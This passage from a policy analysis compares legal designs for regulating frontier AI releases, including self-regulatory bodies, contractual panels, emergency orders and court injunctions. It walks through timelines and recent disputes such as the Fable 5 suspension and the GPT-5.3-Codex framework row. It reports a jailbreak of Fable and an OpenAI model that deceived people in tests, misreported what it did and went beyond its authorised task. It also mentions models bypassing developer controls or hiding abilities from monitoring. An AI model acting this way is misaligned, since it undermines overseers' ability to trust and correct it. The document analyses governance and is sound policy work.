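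The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement. The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold, so the law remained in force in that circuit except in Louisiana, where it was already blocked. The states that lost in the Sixth Circuit and Gulf Coast Racing, a plaintiff in the Fifth, have asked the Supreme Court to hear their cases. Supreme Court Report, a site that tracks the Court's docket, has estimated a 28% chance that the justices will take Gulf Coast's case, compared with about 4% for an ordinary paid petition.

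An AI statute could avoid much of this dispute by explicitly giving the supervising agency power to direct investigations, stop lawsuits and suspend sanctions. The statute should spell these powers out, particularly since *Loper Bright* lets judges reject an agency's reading of vague wording.

### Whether FINRA itself is secure

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA wanted to expel a broker through an expedited process. As the Cato Institute explains, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., found that FINRA probably could not expel a member this way before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of the securities business, so winning later might not have saved it.

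The court decided only whether to protect Alpine while the case continued, and it let FINRA's proceedings go on as long as the expulsion did not take effect. It did not hold that FINRA was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

FINRA also has a stronger position than the horseracing Authority. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, take over enforcement of FINRA's rules, remove FINRA's directors for cause and withdraw FINRA's recognition. The Fifth Circuit listed these powers when it distinguished the two bodies, but it expressly left open whether FINRA is constitutional. It also noted that the older decisions in FINRA's favour had considered its power to make rules, not to enforce them.

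The New Civil Liberties Alliance is now challenging that gap in court. Its *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes its brief for Frank Black, a broker who spent ten years contesting more than $70,000 in sanctions. The group argues that FINRA is either part of the government, in which case it must obey the Constitution, or a private body that the SEC supervises too little. It says SEC commissioners usually know nothing about ongoing FINRA investigations. The group is an advocate in the case, but the weakness it describes is real in any scheme where the supervisor gets involved only on appeal.

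In October 2026, another broker asked the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA can impose fines through its own disciplinary process (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*). An AI SRO that copied FINRA would therefore depend on a model whose legal status is uncertain.

### When a developer could demand a jury

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a person accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties. The SEC had used its own judge to impose a $300,000 penalty on a hedge fund manager and his firm. The Court reasoned that the claim resembled an ordinary fraud suit and that the penalty was meant to punish, so the case belonged in a court.

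*Jarkesy* probably would not require a jury before an agency blocked a model, since an order to delay a release is not a money penalty. It is less certain that an agency could impose a fine without a jury. If a developer lied about a model's risks, the claim would look much like fraud, for which *Jarkesy* required a jury. If the developer skipped a test that the SRO had recently created, the case would be closer to *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Court let an agency impose workplace safety fines without a jury. *Jarkesy* narrowed that precedent but did not overrule it.

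It is unclear how *Jarkesy* applies to a private SRO, because the right to a jury limits the government. On 16 June 2026, the Sixth Circuit ruled against Eric Smith, a firm owner who argued that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it. But the court also raised doubts about jury trials that could affect both FINRA and the SEC (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). In July, the court declined to hold a full rehearing in what appears to be the same case (Bantz, *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*, 2026).

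The safest design would let the SRO order more testing or delay a release, subject to review. The supervisor would handle large fines, as in Thomas's proposal, but would seek them in court.

### Who may appoint and remove the regulators

The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, objects to FINRA even if the SEC supervises it closely. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, its lawyer Morgan (2026) relies on the Appointments Clause, under which the president, a court or the head of a department must appoint federal officers, and the Senate must approve the most senior. FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal law but are not appointed this way. Morgan concludes that an AI version would be unconstitutional for the same reason, however useful it might be. He also complains that FINRA denies the people it regulates the full protection of the Bill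 of Rights.

Defenders can reply that the clause covers only government officers. The Fifth Circuit accepted this argument for the horseracing Authority, though it struck down the Authority's enforcement powers. The court applied the test from *Lebron* (1995), under which a corporation is part of the government if the government creates it by special law to pursue government objectives and keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Authority failed this test because its founders had incorporated it in Delaware before the horseracing law passed, and it chose its own board.

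The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* describes a brief that rejects this test and argues that directors with significant power under federal law should count as officers, whatever Congress calls their employer. Otherwise, Congress could escape constitutional limits by giving public power to private companies. The Fifth Circuit answered that the private nondelegation doctrine already prevents this. That answer is reasonable only if courts apply the doctrine strictly, which is a problem for defenders who want an SRO with a lot of freedom.

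Government appointment of the board also has opposite effects under the two doctrines. In *Consumers' Research*, the FCC's power to appoint the company's board helped show that the company was subordinate, but under *Lebron* the same power could help turn an SRO into a government body. Thomas's original idea of building on the Frontier Model Forum, which already exists and has its own board, may therefore be legally safer than having Congress create a new corporation.

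Congress could avoid the problem by setting up a public board. But its members would need proper appointments, and the president would probably need the power to remove them. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on 29 June 2026 that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove FTC commissioners, overruling a 1935 precedent, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The Court treated making rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in court as executive powers, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter* explains. It exempted the Federal Reserve, but National Law Review's *The House Is White* notes that the reasoning could extend to the SEC.

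Thomas infers that no supervising agency can now be independent of the president, so independence has to come from the SRO's board. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. This would protect the members' jobs but not necessarily their decisions, because the nondelegation doctrine requires the supervisor to have the last word, and after *Slaughter* the president controls the supervisor. A president who wanted a model released could have the supervisor overrule the board. The board could still make political interference more visible by publishing its findings.

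### The supervision dilemma

The Cato Institute argues that if the government supervises a self-regulatory organization (SRO) loosely, private people may be using public power unconstitutionally, while tight supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

American securities regulation moved from the first problem towards the second. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the 1930s, wanted stock exchanges to lead while the government kept a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". After self-regulation repeatedly fell short, Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975. The resulting system can be slow. FINRA took four years to investigate and penalise Black, the SEC took four more to decide his appeal, and a second round at both bodies took another two.

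But the Constitution does not require the SEC to take four years. Congress could give an AI supervisor deadlines and enough staff to meet them, and require the SRO to get the supervisor's approval only for decisions with serious consequences. The SRO could then revise its tests, carry out audits and publish guidance fairly freely.

Cato recommends this kind of division, with several specialised private evaluators, each under an agency that knows the subject, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for cyberattacks. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them. An agency would have to make or promptly review any decision to force disclosure, punish a developer or suspend a release before that decision took effect.

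Separating testing from coercion makes good legal sense. The case for having many evaluators is less convincing, because one frontier model can create both cyber and biological risks, and several agencies would need to hire scarce experts. The common minimum standards are meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

### An order to block a release

Suppose an SRO finds that a new model gives dangerous help with biological weapons and orders the developer not to release it. The order takes effect that day, and the supervisor reviews it only if the developer appeals.

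This order would be hard to defend in the Fifth Circuit, because a private body, without an agency's agreement, would be stopping a company from selling its product. That court ruled against the horseracing Authority even though its decisions could be reviewed later. The SRO's best argument would be that its supervisor, like the SEC, had strong powers of its own. The Sixth Circuit would be more likely to uphold the scheme in general if the supervisor could review the order afresh, though the developer could still challenge how the SRO had used its power in this case.

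The D.C. court's decision in *Alpine* is harder to apply. Blocking one model is less drastic than expelling a company, because the developer can keep selling its older models. But a long delay could make the new model obsolete before anyone reviewed the order. A small developer with only one product might have a case nearly as strong as Alpine's.

| Feature of the order | More likely to survive | Less likely to survive |
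|---|---|---|
| Start | The supervisor confirms it first | It binds the developer before any government review |
| Review | Fresh, on the full evidence, with a short deadline | Limited to procedure, or with no deadline |
| Standard | The supervisor approved it and could have changed it | The SRO wrote it alone |
| Supervisor's powers | It can suspend the order, take over the case or act by itself | It can act only on the developer's appeal |
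| Decision-makers | People with no stake in a rival developer | Employees of rival developers |
| Effect | A short hold on one model | An indefinite ban or expulsion |

Due process restricts people from regulating their own competitors, so it matters who makes a private regulator's decisions. The Fifth Circuit rejected this due process objection to the horseracing law partly because the law has strict rules on directors' financial interests. An AI SRO would be easier to challenge if it let one developer's employees rule on a rival's release.

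It would be constitutionally safest for Congress itself to forbid a developer to release a frontier model until a fixed period after submitting it for tests, so that the SRO did not need to issue the order. American merger law similarly requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and normally wait 30 days. The SRO would report its findings during the waiting period, and the supervisor would decide whether to extend the ban. The SRO's recommendation would have no legal force on its own, much like the private company's figures in *Consumers' Research*.

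### A panel bound by contract

A voluntary panel avoids most of these problems because its power comes from its members' consent, not from the government. Developers could sign contracts promising to submit their models, wait for a ruling and obey it. The private nondelegation doctrine, the Appointments Clause and the right to a jury would not normally apply. If a member broke its promise, the panel could sue for breach of contract, and a judge might order the member to comply.

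The consent has to be real, though. People in horseracing must agree to the Authority's rules before they can take part in a covered race. According to FBT Gibbons, courts have let several challenges proceed over whether those people knowingly and voluntarily gave up their constitutional rights. If Congress required developers to join an AI panel before selling models in the United States, the panel could no longer rely on consent in the same way. Thomas's interim plan falls in between, since a developer that refused to follow the standards would lose federal contracts but could still sell to everyone else.

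A contractual panel also has limited power. It cannot bind a developer that never signed, compel outsiders to produce documents or punish a member with the authority of the state. American courts often refuse to enforce a fixed payment for breach of contract if the sum is meant to punish, so a member might escape large fines even if it had agreed to them. A member that expected an unfavourable ruling could also leave when its contract allowed, unless it had promised, before knowing the test results, to submit its next model.

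## How each model affects deployment timelines

A developer with a launch date wants to know how long a regulator can delay its release, while the regulator wants enough time to find out whether the model is dangerous. These aims conflict most when the evidence is disputed and the launch is close.

### A disputed release, day by day

A developer plans to release a model in the United States and Europe on day 30. On day 10, an external evaluator reports signs that the model can help an unskilled attacker break into well-defended computer networks. The developer disagrees, arguing that weaker models already on the market can do much the same.

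These timelines are for a case in which the developer contests every decision and each decision-maker uses all the time it has. Neither an AI panel nor an AI SRO exists yet, so their timings are guesses. The deadlines for an emergency order come mostly from a pending bill.

| | Who can stop the release | First day it can stop | What the developer may do meanwhile | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
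| Voluntary panel | The panel, if the developer has agreed to obey it | Day 11 (assumed) | Retest and fix the model; resign and release it if its contract allows | Day 36 (assumed) |
| Supervised SRO | The SRO, once its supervisor confirms the hold | Day 12 (assumed) | Retest and fix the model; appeal | Day 94 from the supervisor, day 184 from a court (both assumed) |
| State disclosure law | Nobody, on these facts | Never | Release on day 30 | None on safety; a lawsuit over a fine might take a year or more (assumed) |
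| Emergency order | The Commerce Secretary | Day 16 (assumes three days' notice) | Fix the model and ask the Secretary to lift the order; request a hearing | Day 46 from the Secretary, day 107 from a court (assumed) |
| Court injunction | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Day 29 (assumed) | Anything lawful, including an early release | Day 119 (assumed) |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Day 104 (assumed) | Release on day 30, or launch elsewhere first | About two years after a court challenge begins (assumed) |

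The panel's staff ask for a hold on day 11, a second evaluator repeats the tests in ten days, and the staff rule on day 22. A review committee and an appeal board then take a week each. This schedule is ambitious, since the Third Point dispute in London took 19 days even though it ended without a hearing and needed no laboratory tests.

Because Thomas sets no time limits for his SRO, the table allows ten days for new tests, two weeks each for settlement talks, a formal decision and an appeal to the SRO's board, 30 days for the supervisor and 90 for a court. A real SRO could be much slower, as the ten-year FINRA case against Frank Black suggests. The developer would care most about how long the hold lasted. If it lasted through every appeal, the model would launch 154 days late. If it expired after 30 days, the developer could launch on day 42 and continue the dispute.

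The state laws cause almost no delay, since the developer can publish the required report on launch day. The evaluator's warning is not a "critical safety incident", so it does not start a reporting deadline. If the release broke the developer's own framework, the Attorney General could seek a fine while customers kept using the model.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the timings for an emergency order. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours, in this example until day 13, to tell the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so a developer that asks on day 16 gets a decision by day 46. The Secretary can then issue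 a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew it after making a new finding.

Courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. They could review the final order, but it would stay in force unless a judge suspended it. The court in Washington, D.C., would have to set a schedule within ten days of a lawsuit but would have no deadline for ruling. If the developer sued on day 47 and the court took 60 days, it would rule on day 107. The final order would lapse on day 136, quite possibly before an appeals court ruled.

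Fixing the model could be much faster. The order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. A developer that added safeguards and applied on day 20 would have an answer by day 34, only four days after its planned launch.

The developer's argument about weaker models would also matter. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), help with a cyber weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". The Secretary would therefore need to compare the model with its competitors, a comparison the evaluator might not have made.

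Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators also have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but only a judge can stop the model. Baker Botts mentions no timetable for the court. The table assumes that the Commerce Department files its case on day 20, the judge rules on a preliminary injunction on day 29, and a full judgment takes another 90 days. If the department needed longer to prepare, it could ask for a temporary restraining order. Under ordinary federal rules, a restraining order issued without hearing the other side lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for the same period.

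This route gives the developer a reason to hurry. If it learned on day 13 that the department was preparing a case, it could release the model on day 14. A hold that starts as soon as the evaluator reports a problem would prevent this, even if it lasted only a few days.

The table's hypothetical timeline for Europe has the Commission asking for information on day 14, evaluating the model for 60 days and then negotiating for 30. The AI Act sets no fixed timetable, so the Commission could move faster in an emergency. Otherwise, Europeans could use the model for 74 days before any restriction. A cautious developer might launch on time in the United States but wait for the Commission before launching in Europe.

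### Voluntary access before release

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for early government access to AI models. The system covers models whose cyber abilities exceed a threshold that the government sets through classified tests. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to "other trusted partners", and the public release may come later still.

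The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval before release. It also does not require the government to reach a conclusion within the 30 days. In the example, officials with access from day 0 might have had their own test results by the time the evaluator reported on day 10. Those results could help settle the dispute, but the order would not let officials stop the launch.

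The order expanded an existing practice. According to EY, the administration had announced on 5 May that several leading developers would voluntarily give CAISI access to their models before release.

Hassabis's proposal also begins with voluntary tests. Kahn reports that developers would submit models at least 30 days before release, whereas under the executive order 30 days is the maximum. The developer in the example would just meet this deadline and, while the tests were voluntary, could launch on day 30 whatever they found. If the tests became compulsory, the body would need a rule for disputes still open on launch day.

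### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The administration forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market ten days after signing an order that relied on cooperation. Anthropic had released it on 9 June. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Export controls can apply to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* described the directive as the first known use of export controls of its kind.

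The government had learned that Amazon researchers could jailbreak Fable, meaning they could get around some of its safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company complied with the directive, but argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

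The dispute ended in stages. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

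It is hard to judge whether the suspension was justified. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same attack demonstration. This is a good argument against singling out Fable, but it comes from the company that wanted the controls lifted. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. However, it also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

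Early access did not prevent the dispute. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards before launch. They found no jailbreak that worked broadly, but Anthropic expected that people would find narrower ones. A panel that approved a model would face the same problem, so it would need a procedure for reopening its decision when somebody found a new weakness.

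Eighteen days is shorter than several of the waits in the table. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could have kept Fable offline until 27 July, 45 days after the directive. But Anthropic would have received written reasons, known when the order would lapse and had a right to a hearing. The bill would also bar federal officials from using any other means to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, though they might try to get around this by citing a less serious danger.

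The informal process left some uncertainty even after it ended, because the Commerce Department said it "reserves the right to reevaluate" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued over the controls, but most lawsuits take longer than 18 days to reach judgment.

The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default. Because the White House had only made a request, OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal.

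### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. No regulator or panel had ruled on the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model deceived people more than its predecessor did, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking for further instructions.

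An internal decision can be faster than any of the outside procedures because the company already has the model, the test results and the authority to stop. It doesn't need to negotiate access with an evaluator or give anyone a hearing. An outside regulator should be careful not to weaken this advantage. If a developer thought that every bad internal result would start a long official investigation, it might run fewer tests or avoid recording the results.

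Still, OpenAI set the standard and decided whether the model met it. The same method would have produced no delay if the managers had overruled the safety staff. In the worked example, the developer has already rejected the evaluator's finding, so the developer's own judgment is in dispute.

OpenAI also had reasons to be careful that might not apply next time. It faced intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, and it had other new products to sell. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had unveiled GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and added two more models to the GPT-6 range the week before the announcement. A company with one new model and no other source of revenue would find it much harder to hold that model back.

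### Length, uncertainty and rivals

A long review costs a developer sales and delays whatever benefits the model offers. But a 30-day review may delay a launch by less than 30 days, because the developer can prepare its servers, documents and marketing while the testers work. Adding testers can reduce the delay further. So can giving them an early version before the safeguards are finished, though the results may not hold for the final model.

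Unpredictable review times can push back launch dates even if the average review is short. Suppose one regulator always takes 30 days, while another takes five days in half of its cases and 55 in the other half. Both average 30 days, but a developer that has promised customers a launch date has to plan for 55 days under the second regulator. Anthropic's customers faced a worse version of this problem in June, because nobody could tell them whether Fable would return in a day or a year.

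Deadlines help only if something definite happens when they expire. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lapses at its deadline, and the developer can then release the model unless the Secretary has issued a final order. The developer therefore knows the longest it will wait for the next decision, but not how long the whole dispute will last, because the Secretary can keep renewing a final order if the danger continues. A rule that kept the model off the market until the regulator finished would be safer in the short term, but it would let a slow regulator block a release by doing nothing.

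A delay puts more competitive pressure on a company when its rivals don't have to wait too. During the 18 days when Fable was unavailable, customers could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same software flaws. A ten-day hold on one company may cost it more than a 30-day wait that applies to everybody, especially if customers sign long contracts with its rivals in the meantime.

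A compulsory SRO or a statute can impose the same wait on every developer in its market, which a voluntary panel cannot, but the delay would hurt some companies more than others. A developer that is months ahead can wait a month and still lead, while one racing to match a competitor's new model might lose most of its expected sales. The pressure to release quickly grows when foreign developers can serve the same customers without a review. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, came close to the best American models much sooner than many people had expected, according to Kahn.

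This pressure can also affect the decision itself. A regulator that repeatedly hears that a Chinese model is about to overtake its members may approve a release before the tests are complete. Shortening reviews would relieve some of the pressure, but a test that needs three weeks will produce a worse result if it is done in one.

### Fast mistakes and interim measures

A quick decision can block a harmless model or release a dangerous one, and the same weak test can cause both mistakes. Suppose ten of 100 disputed models are dangerous, and a quick test flags eight of those ten but also 18 of the 90 harmless models. A panel that blocks every flagged model will block 26, 18 of them harmless, and release two dangerous ones.

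The figures are invented, but every panel would face the same tradeoff. The less evidence a panel requires before blocking a model, the more dangerous models it will stop and the more harmless ones it will delay. Better tests can reduce both kinds of mistake, but they usually take longer.

Interim measures let a regulator act on weak evidence before making a final decision. The simplest is a short hold while a second evaluator repeats the test. In the worked example, a hold from day 11 to day 21 would disrupt the developer's plans very little, because it did not plan to launch until day 30. If the evaluator reported on day 29, the same ten-day hold would push the launch past day 30, so testing early reduces the delay a hold causes.

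A regulator can also restrict part of a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order could apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while a particular safeguard was missing. The developer in the example might launch on day 30 with the disputed cyber functions turned off or limited to organisations that defend critical infrastructure. The staged return of Mythos 5 worked roughly this way.

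A partial restriction has to be one the developer can carry out. The June directive covered only foreign nationals, but it shut out American customers as well. If the government had first asked Anthropic how to separate the two groups, it would have learned that an immediate order would affect both. A few hours' consultation may be worthwhile even in an emergency, unless an attack is already under way.

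Representative Ted Lieu's bill offers a wider range of measures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the Secretary of Homeland Security could slow a model down or limit its computing power or user access, short of a full shutdown. The developer could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours. The Secretary could use these powers only after certain incidents, such as a model causing at least $100 million in damage or hiding an ability from monitoring, so an evaluator's warning on day 10 would not normally be enough to trigger them.

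Shutting down a model already in use can also cause harm, because a hospital or a power company might depend on it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) includes the option of moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the technology. Anthropic does something similar on a smaller scale when it sends requests blocked by Fable's classifier to its older Opus 4.8 model. A model usually has no such users before release, which is a good reason to settle disputes then if possible.

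An interim hold on deployment can become a ban in practice if nobody has to justify extending it. An early expiry date and a duty to produce new evidence at each renewal would make this less likely. For an open-weight model, the hold has to start before the weights are published, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

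## How predictable compliance is under each model

A developer that knows how long a review will take still has to work out what the regulator will allow. It needs to know whether it can find out beforehand if it may do something, whether the regulator will treat it the same way as a rival in the same position, and whether the rule will still apply next year, when a model now in training is ready.

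Developers care a great deal about predictability. After the government's interventions in June 2026, AI companies complained that its approach was ad hoc, and the Bloomberg report in Claims Journal presented the Treasury's plan for a FINRA-like body as a source of more certainty. An industry-run body can tell a developer clearly whether a planned release complies if it takes questions in advance. Statutes should treat similar cases more consistently and change less from year to year, but the first AI laws have not yet shown that they do.

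### Precise rules and open standards

A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what people may do, while a standard, such as a duty to drive safely, leaves a decision-maker to work out the details afterwards.

OpenAI's policies contain both standards and rules. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main safety framework, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a highly capable model. This is a standard, and two competent reviewers could disagree about whether OpenAI had met it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes something closer to a rule. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, and anyone with the logs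 could check whether they did.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs of precise rules and general standards. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to think through the likely cases beforehand. A standard costs more to apply, because companies have to pay for advice on what it probably means and a judge then has to decide. The better choice depends largely on how often similar cases arise. If a rule takes 1,000 hours to write and 10 hours to apply to each case, while a standard takes 100 hours to write and 100 to apply, the two take the same total time after ten cases, and the rule takes less from then on.

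Frontier AI may never produce even ten similar cases, because there are few developers and their models differ. A rule tied to a particular test also loses its value once models outgrow the test. This favours standards over rules for hard questions, such as whether a safeguard is good enough. Reporting deadlines and filing duties recur in much the same form, so legislatures can sensibly write rules for them, as they have already done.

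Kaplow also noted that precedent can turn a standard into something like a rule. The first company has to act without knowing what a court will consider "reasonable" on its facts, but once the court has decided, the next company in that position knows what the standard requires.

### Asking before acting

An advance ruling solves the first company's problem by interpreting the standard while the company can still change its plans. The Takeover Panel depends on such rulings because it expects bidders to follow the spirit of the Code as well as its wording, and bidders need a way to learn what the spirit requires before they break it. Mukwiri explains in *The Myth of Tactical Litigation in UK Takeovers* that the Panel expects the parties to ask it beforehand.

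His example is the 2000 contest for Hyder, a Welsh utility company. Speculation was pushing up Hyder's share price while two bidders competed for the company, and the Code had no specific rule for ending the contest by sealed bids. The Panel told the bidders to submit sealed bids anyway. Their lawyers could not have predicted this from the Code, but they knew the procedure before they had to bid. The Code later gained written rules for such auctions.

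In 1987, the Panel cited this flexibility in opposing European legislation. It thought statutory rules would either have to be less strict, and so protect shareholders less, or stay as broad as before, with nobody able to relax them in a hard case. The Panel was defending its own powers, but anyone drafting an AI statute faces much the same choice.

An advance ruling is useful only if the developer can rely on it. Under the Takeover Code, companies may rely on a ruling but not on informal guidance. For AI, a ruling also has to allow for new evidence. The FTC's rules on advisory opinions are a good model for this, because the FTC can withdraw an opinion but will not take action against a company that disclosed all the relevant facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and stopped promptly when told to. An AI panel could likewise reopen an approval without punishing the developer for relying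 on it.

Statutory regulators can give advance rulings, but SB 53 gives developers no way to ask for one. A private panel could give one, but the ruling would not protect the developer from a state lawsuit unless a statute made it a defence.

Unpublished rulings help only the company that asked. Most of the Takeover Panel's day-to-day decisions stay private, which works tolerably well in London because the same banks and law firms advise on bid after bid and remember what the Panel told them. A new AI developer would have no such advisers, so it would have to rely on the written rules without knowing, as established members would, how an AI panel really behaved. Outsiders also could not check whether the panel had treated two developers alike.

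The panel could publish its rulings without names or security details, but with only a few developers, readers could often guess which company was involved. The panel might therefore have to delay publishing a ruling until the developer had fixed any weakness it described. The delay would be a minor drawback compared with the benefit of letting everyone read the panel's decisions.

The panel would also have to decide how closely to follow its earlier rulings. Armour and Skeel, whom Mukwiri quotes, praise the Takeover Panel for avoiding the courts' "precedential niceties". A panel that can ignore its past decisions corrects mistakes quickly, but a developer cannot plan a year of training around a decision that next year's members may drop. As a compromise, the panel could reasonably follow its published rulings unless it explained why it was departing from them, and apply a new interpretation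 only to later releases unless the danger was urgent.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out.

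Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The dispute is about one row of a table in the framework:

| Column | Entry for High cybersecurity capability |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations |
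| Risk | More cyberattacks. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its ability to track and reduce all other risks |
| Safeguards | Several, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" |

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

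The Midas Project argued that a model treated as High needed the misalignment safeguards, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In the system card, it had admitted that the framework's wording "is ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. A spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

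OpenAI's reading fits the apparent purpose of the misalignment safeguards, which seem to address the second risk in the table, a risk that arises only when a model has long-range autonomy. The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better, because the safeguards column contains no such condition. Elsewhere, the framework also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any tracked category, but this doesn't settle the matter because it appears among "potential" responses to long-range autonomy.

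The choice of reading mattered because OpenAI would probably have failed the stricter one. It was monitoring its employees' use of Codex, but not in real time, and it acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of computer tasks, and on its own experts' judgment. Outside tests gave mixed results. CAISI found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, but the model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy.

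California's Attorney General never said publicly who was right. His office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December, ten months later, no official finding had become public.

### How a panel and a court would have decided it

If a panel had existed, OpenAI could have asked it about the wording before the launch. Its staff could have decided what one row of a table meant in a day or two, since this required no laboratory work. Deciding whether the model had long-range autonomy would have taken longer, but several outside evaluators had already tested it. Even if OpenAI had appealed twice, the dispute would have lasted about a month at the pace assumed in the earlier timeline.

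Because the disputed safeguards concerned use inside OpenAI, the panel might have allowed the public release but required closer monitoring of employees' use until better tests existed. It could also have made OpenAI correct the framework before relying on the new reading. An advance ruling would have addressed The Midas Project's strongest complaint, that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release.

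But OpenAI would have had to ask the panel. If it had been sure of its own reading, the question might have reached the panel only through an outsider's complaint, and the Takeover Panel's rule on standing would probably have excluded a watchdog with no financial interest, such as The Midas Project, which cannot sue under SB 53 either.

To enforce a commitment in court, the Attorney General would need to investigate and then sue. The Hugging Face break-in of mid-July 2026 gives some idea of how long this takes. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, four months after the incident. At the same speed, a case over GPT-5.3-Codex would have begun in June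 2026, and a judgment might have taken another year or more. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the ruling would have concerned a model that few people still used.

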